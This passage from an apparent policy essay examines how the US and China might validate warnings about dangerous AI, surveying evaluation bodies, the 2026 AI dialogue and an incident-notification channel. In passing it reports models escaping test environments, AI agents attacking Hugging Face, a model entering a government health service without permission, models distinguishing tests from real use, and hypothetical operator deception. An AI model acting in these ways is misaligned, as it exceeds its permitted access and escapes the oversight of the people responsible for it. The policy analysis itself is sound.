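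The association is much weaker as a tester. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of evaluating models itself. Some of its members do evaluate models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose reports on Chinese and foreign models have already given Beijing its own evidence. But Singer and colleagues found that the quality of the members' evaluations was sometimes unclear. None of the members could have tested Mythos, because Anthropic would not let China have it.

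Washington would object to changing that. One member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the industry ministry and has an arm that works with the military industry. If American officials were asked to let the association examine an unreleased model, they could reasonably ask whether that member would see the results. They could not easily find out, because the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

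It's also doubtful that Chinese experts could publicly say an American company's warning was right. The case of Xiao Qian of Tsinghua shows how little room they have. On 3 September 2026 she published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. Later that month, Global Times interviewed her and other specialists for its attack on Amodei's essay, and she pointed to the threat that free Chinese models pose to Anthropic's business. The two positions are compatible, but only the second was useful to Chinese state media.

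That may not matter much to a leading developer trying to persuade Beijing, because a private memorandum from Yao or Xue to China's leaders could do more than a published report. But the developer would never know what the memorandum said, and rival companies in America would get nothing from it.

### Bodies with members from both countries

Three international efforts already bring Chinese and Western scientists together. None of them can test an unreleased model.

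The International AI Safety Report summarises research on advanced AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. More than 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, and Andrew Yao was a senior adviser to the first edition. The second edition, published in February 2026, found that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. It also found that testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The second edition has China's backing but not that of the United States, which supported the first edition and is where the leading companies work.

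The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. China has two members, the most any country may have. From Beijing's point of view, the panel is the strongest of all these bodies on appointment and participation. But its task is to summarise existing research on non-military AI for governments, without telling them what to do. It has no laboratory, and companies don't have to show it anything.

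The plainest statements have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings of senior scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants, including Yao, said that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

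That is a behaviour claim, and a leading Chinese scientist signed it in China. A rival official who assumes that only Americans with shares to sell believe in loss of control should find that hard to explain. The signed claim is weaker as confirmation of the evidence, because the signatories had mostly read the same published studies, many of them from the companies.

The bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the report, sits on the UN panel and has taken part in the dialogues. Yao has had a role in the report, the dialogues and the Chinese association. A rival that heard the same warning from all four bodies should not count it as four independent opinions.

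| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it examines | Freedom to publish | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Publishes results, but depends on developers for access | None |
| METR | Its own board | Donors, with free use of some models | Whatever a developer opens to it | Publishes, but developers can remove confidential details | None |
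| China AI Safety and Development Association | Member institutions, with government support | Not clear, though many members are state-backed | Models that its members can obtain | Mostly advises in private | All |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | British government | Published research | The writers control the text | Advisers and a government nominee |
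| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | The UN and voluntary donors | Published research | May not prescribe policy | Two of 40 members |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Private organisers | Donors | Published research | Participants agree a joint text | Senior scientists and former officials |

No body has both real access and Chinese participants, mostly because of political choices. A Chinese specialist could sit in the room while the British institute ran its network attack if the British and US governments and Anthropic all agreed.

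### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments could also pass warnings to each other without a validator. Their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, produced no major agreements, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as closer to "setting up the table". In 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks again (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

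On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He hoped the two leading AI powers would move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That made agreement easier, but export controls had done the most to discredit Amodei's warning in Beijing a week earlier.

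Trump and Xi agreed to the idea at the White House that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has two substantive sentences on it. The countries would hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

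An international inspectorate would be the most direct way to create a validator that both sides trust, but the US administration is unlikely to accept one. American officials wanted to keep the agreement small, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

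Bessent was more ambitious on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that nobody should have illusions about their differences (The Straits Times). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing or human command. These were therefore American expectations.

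Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Beijing's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but did not describe a working channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other, a weaker verb than September's "establish". A few days before the summit, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the mechanism was not yet operating and that contact still ran mostly through senior officials, according to VOA.

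Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the most definite result of the talks, but it appeared in no written statement afterwards (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The official Chinese news agency did report that Xi had asked Trump to help ensure that AI "remains under human control", a broader and vaguer aim (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in December.

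### What nobody has defined

The governments haven't said what counts as an incident. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, since the victim was a private American company and both governments could call it a domestic matter. Mythos's escape from its test environment is even harder to classify, because it harmed nobody outside Anthropic. Most of a leader's evidence of danger will resemble the Mythos case.

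They haven't said who would staff the channel either. Bessent and He are both economic officials, and neither runs an agency that can examine a model. The alert would have to go from a company to an American official, then to a Chinese official, and then to someone able to understand it.

It is also unclear whether the receiver would then owe the sender an acknowledgement, an investigation, a promise not to retaliate, or nothing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

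Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such forums last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. An AI channel might also be closed during a crisis in relations, when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

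### Would an alert be more than cheap talk?

Who could vouch for the evidence depends on whether the receiver has anything to check. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds health statistics. If an American agent got into a Chinese hospital network in the same way and Washington told Beijing, Chinese engineers could look in their own logs. The alert would also embarrass the sender and invite demands for compensation, so nobody would send it without good reason.

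The hard part would be persuading Beijing that the break-in was an accident, since an attacker would also claim that. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

A warning about an accidental intrusion could be much more believable if it comes before the victim notices. Suppose that Beijing starts out thinking accident and attack equally likely, and that senders would give early warning of 60 percent of accidental intrusions but only 3 percent of deliberate attacks. An early warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident to 95 percent. Once Beijing has found the intruder, almost any sender will say it was an accident, so the claim leaves the estimate close to 50 percent.

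However, a government can send an early alert only if it knows about the intrusion. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public. A channel between governments can't be faster than the companies' own monitoring, so requiring companies to report intrusions quickly might do more for the channel's credibility than the telephone line itself.

If the leader warned about something inside a laboratory, such as a new model that deceives its operators, Beijing would have nothing to look up to check the claim. The warning would be cheap talk by the usual definition. Sending it privately would still make it somewhat more credible, because a company or government that wants publicity gains nothing from a confidential message. Suppose a leader that had found no danger would issue a public warning 40 percent of the time, and three-quarters of those warnings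 would be for publicity. Without that motive, it would warn privately only 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that a leader that had found real danger would warn 90 percent of the time either way. A rival that initially saw a 20 percent chance that the leader had found real danger should then raise its estimate to 36 percent after a public warning, or 69 percent after a private one.

Those numbers make the channel look better than it is, because privacy does nothing about the suspicion that the leader wants its rival to stall. Trump opposes slowing AI down, so if his administration told Beijing that an American model had got out of hand, it would be undermining its own policy, and Chinese officials would have good reason to take the warning seriously. For the same reason, the administration would be slow to send one. Anthropic or OpenAI would first have to convince Washington, and the government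 might keep the finding to itself or treat it as an argument for building faster. After Shenzhen, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

Sharing test methods could make this kind of warning more informative. If both governments had agreed in advance how to run and score a test, the warning could include the model's score. Beijing couldn't verify the score immediately, but Chinese models seem to be only four to eight months behind. When they reached the same level, Beijing's own testers could check whether they got a similar result.

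Missile launches offer a modest precedent. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of strategic ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Each side could check whether launches happened as announced, and after years of notices had a long record of the other's accuracy. The AI channel could build a similar record if the two governments set a low threshold for reporting and routinely reported small intrusions into each other's systems. Each admission would be mildly embarrassing, which is a reason to expect them to set the threshold high.
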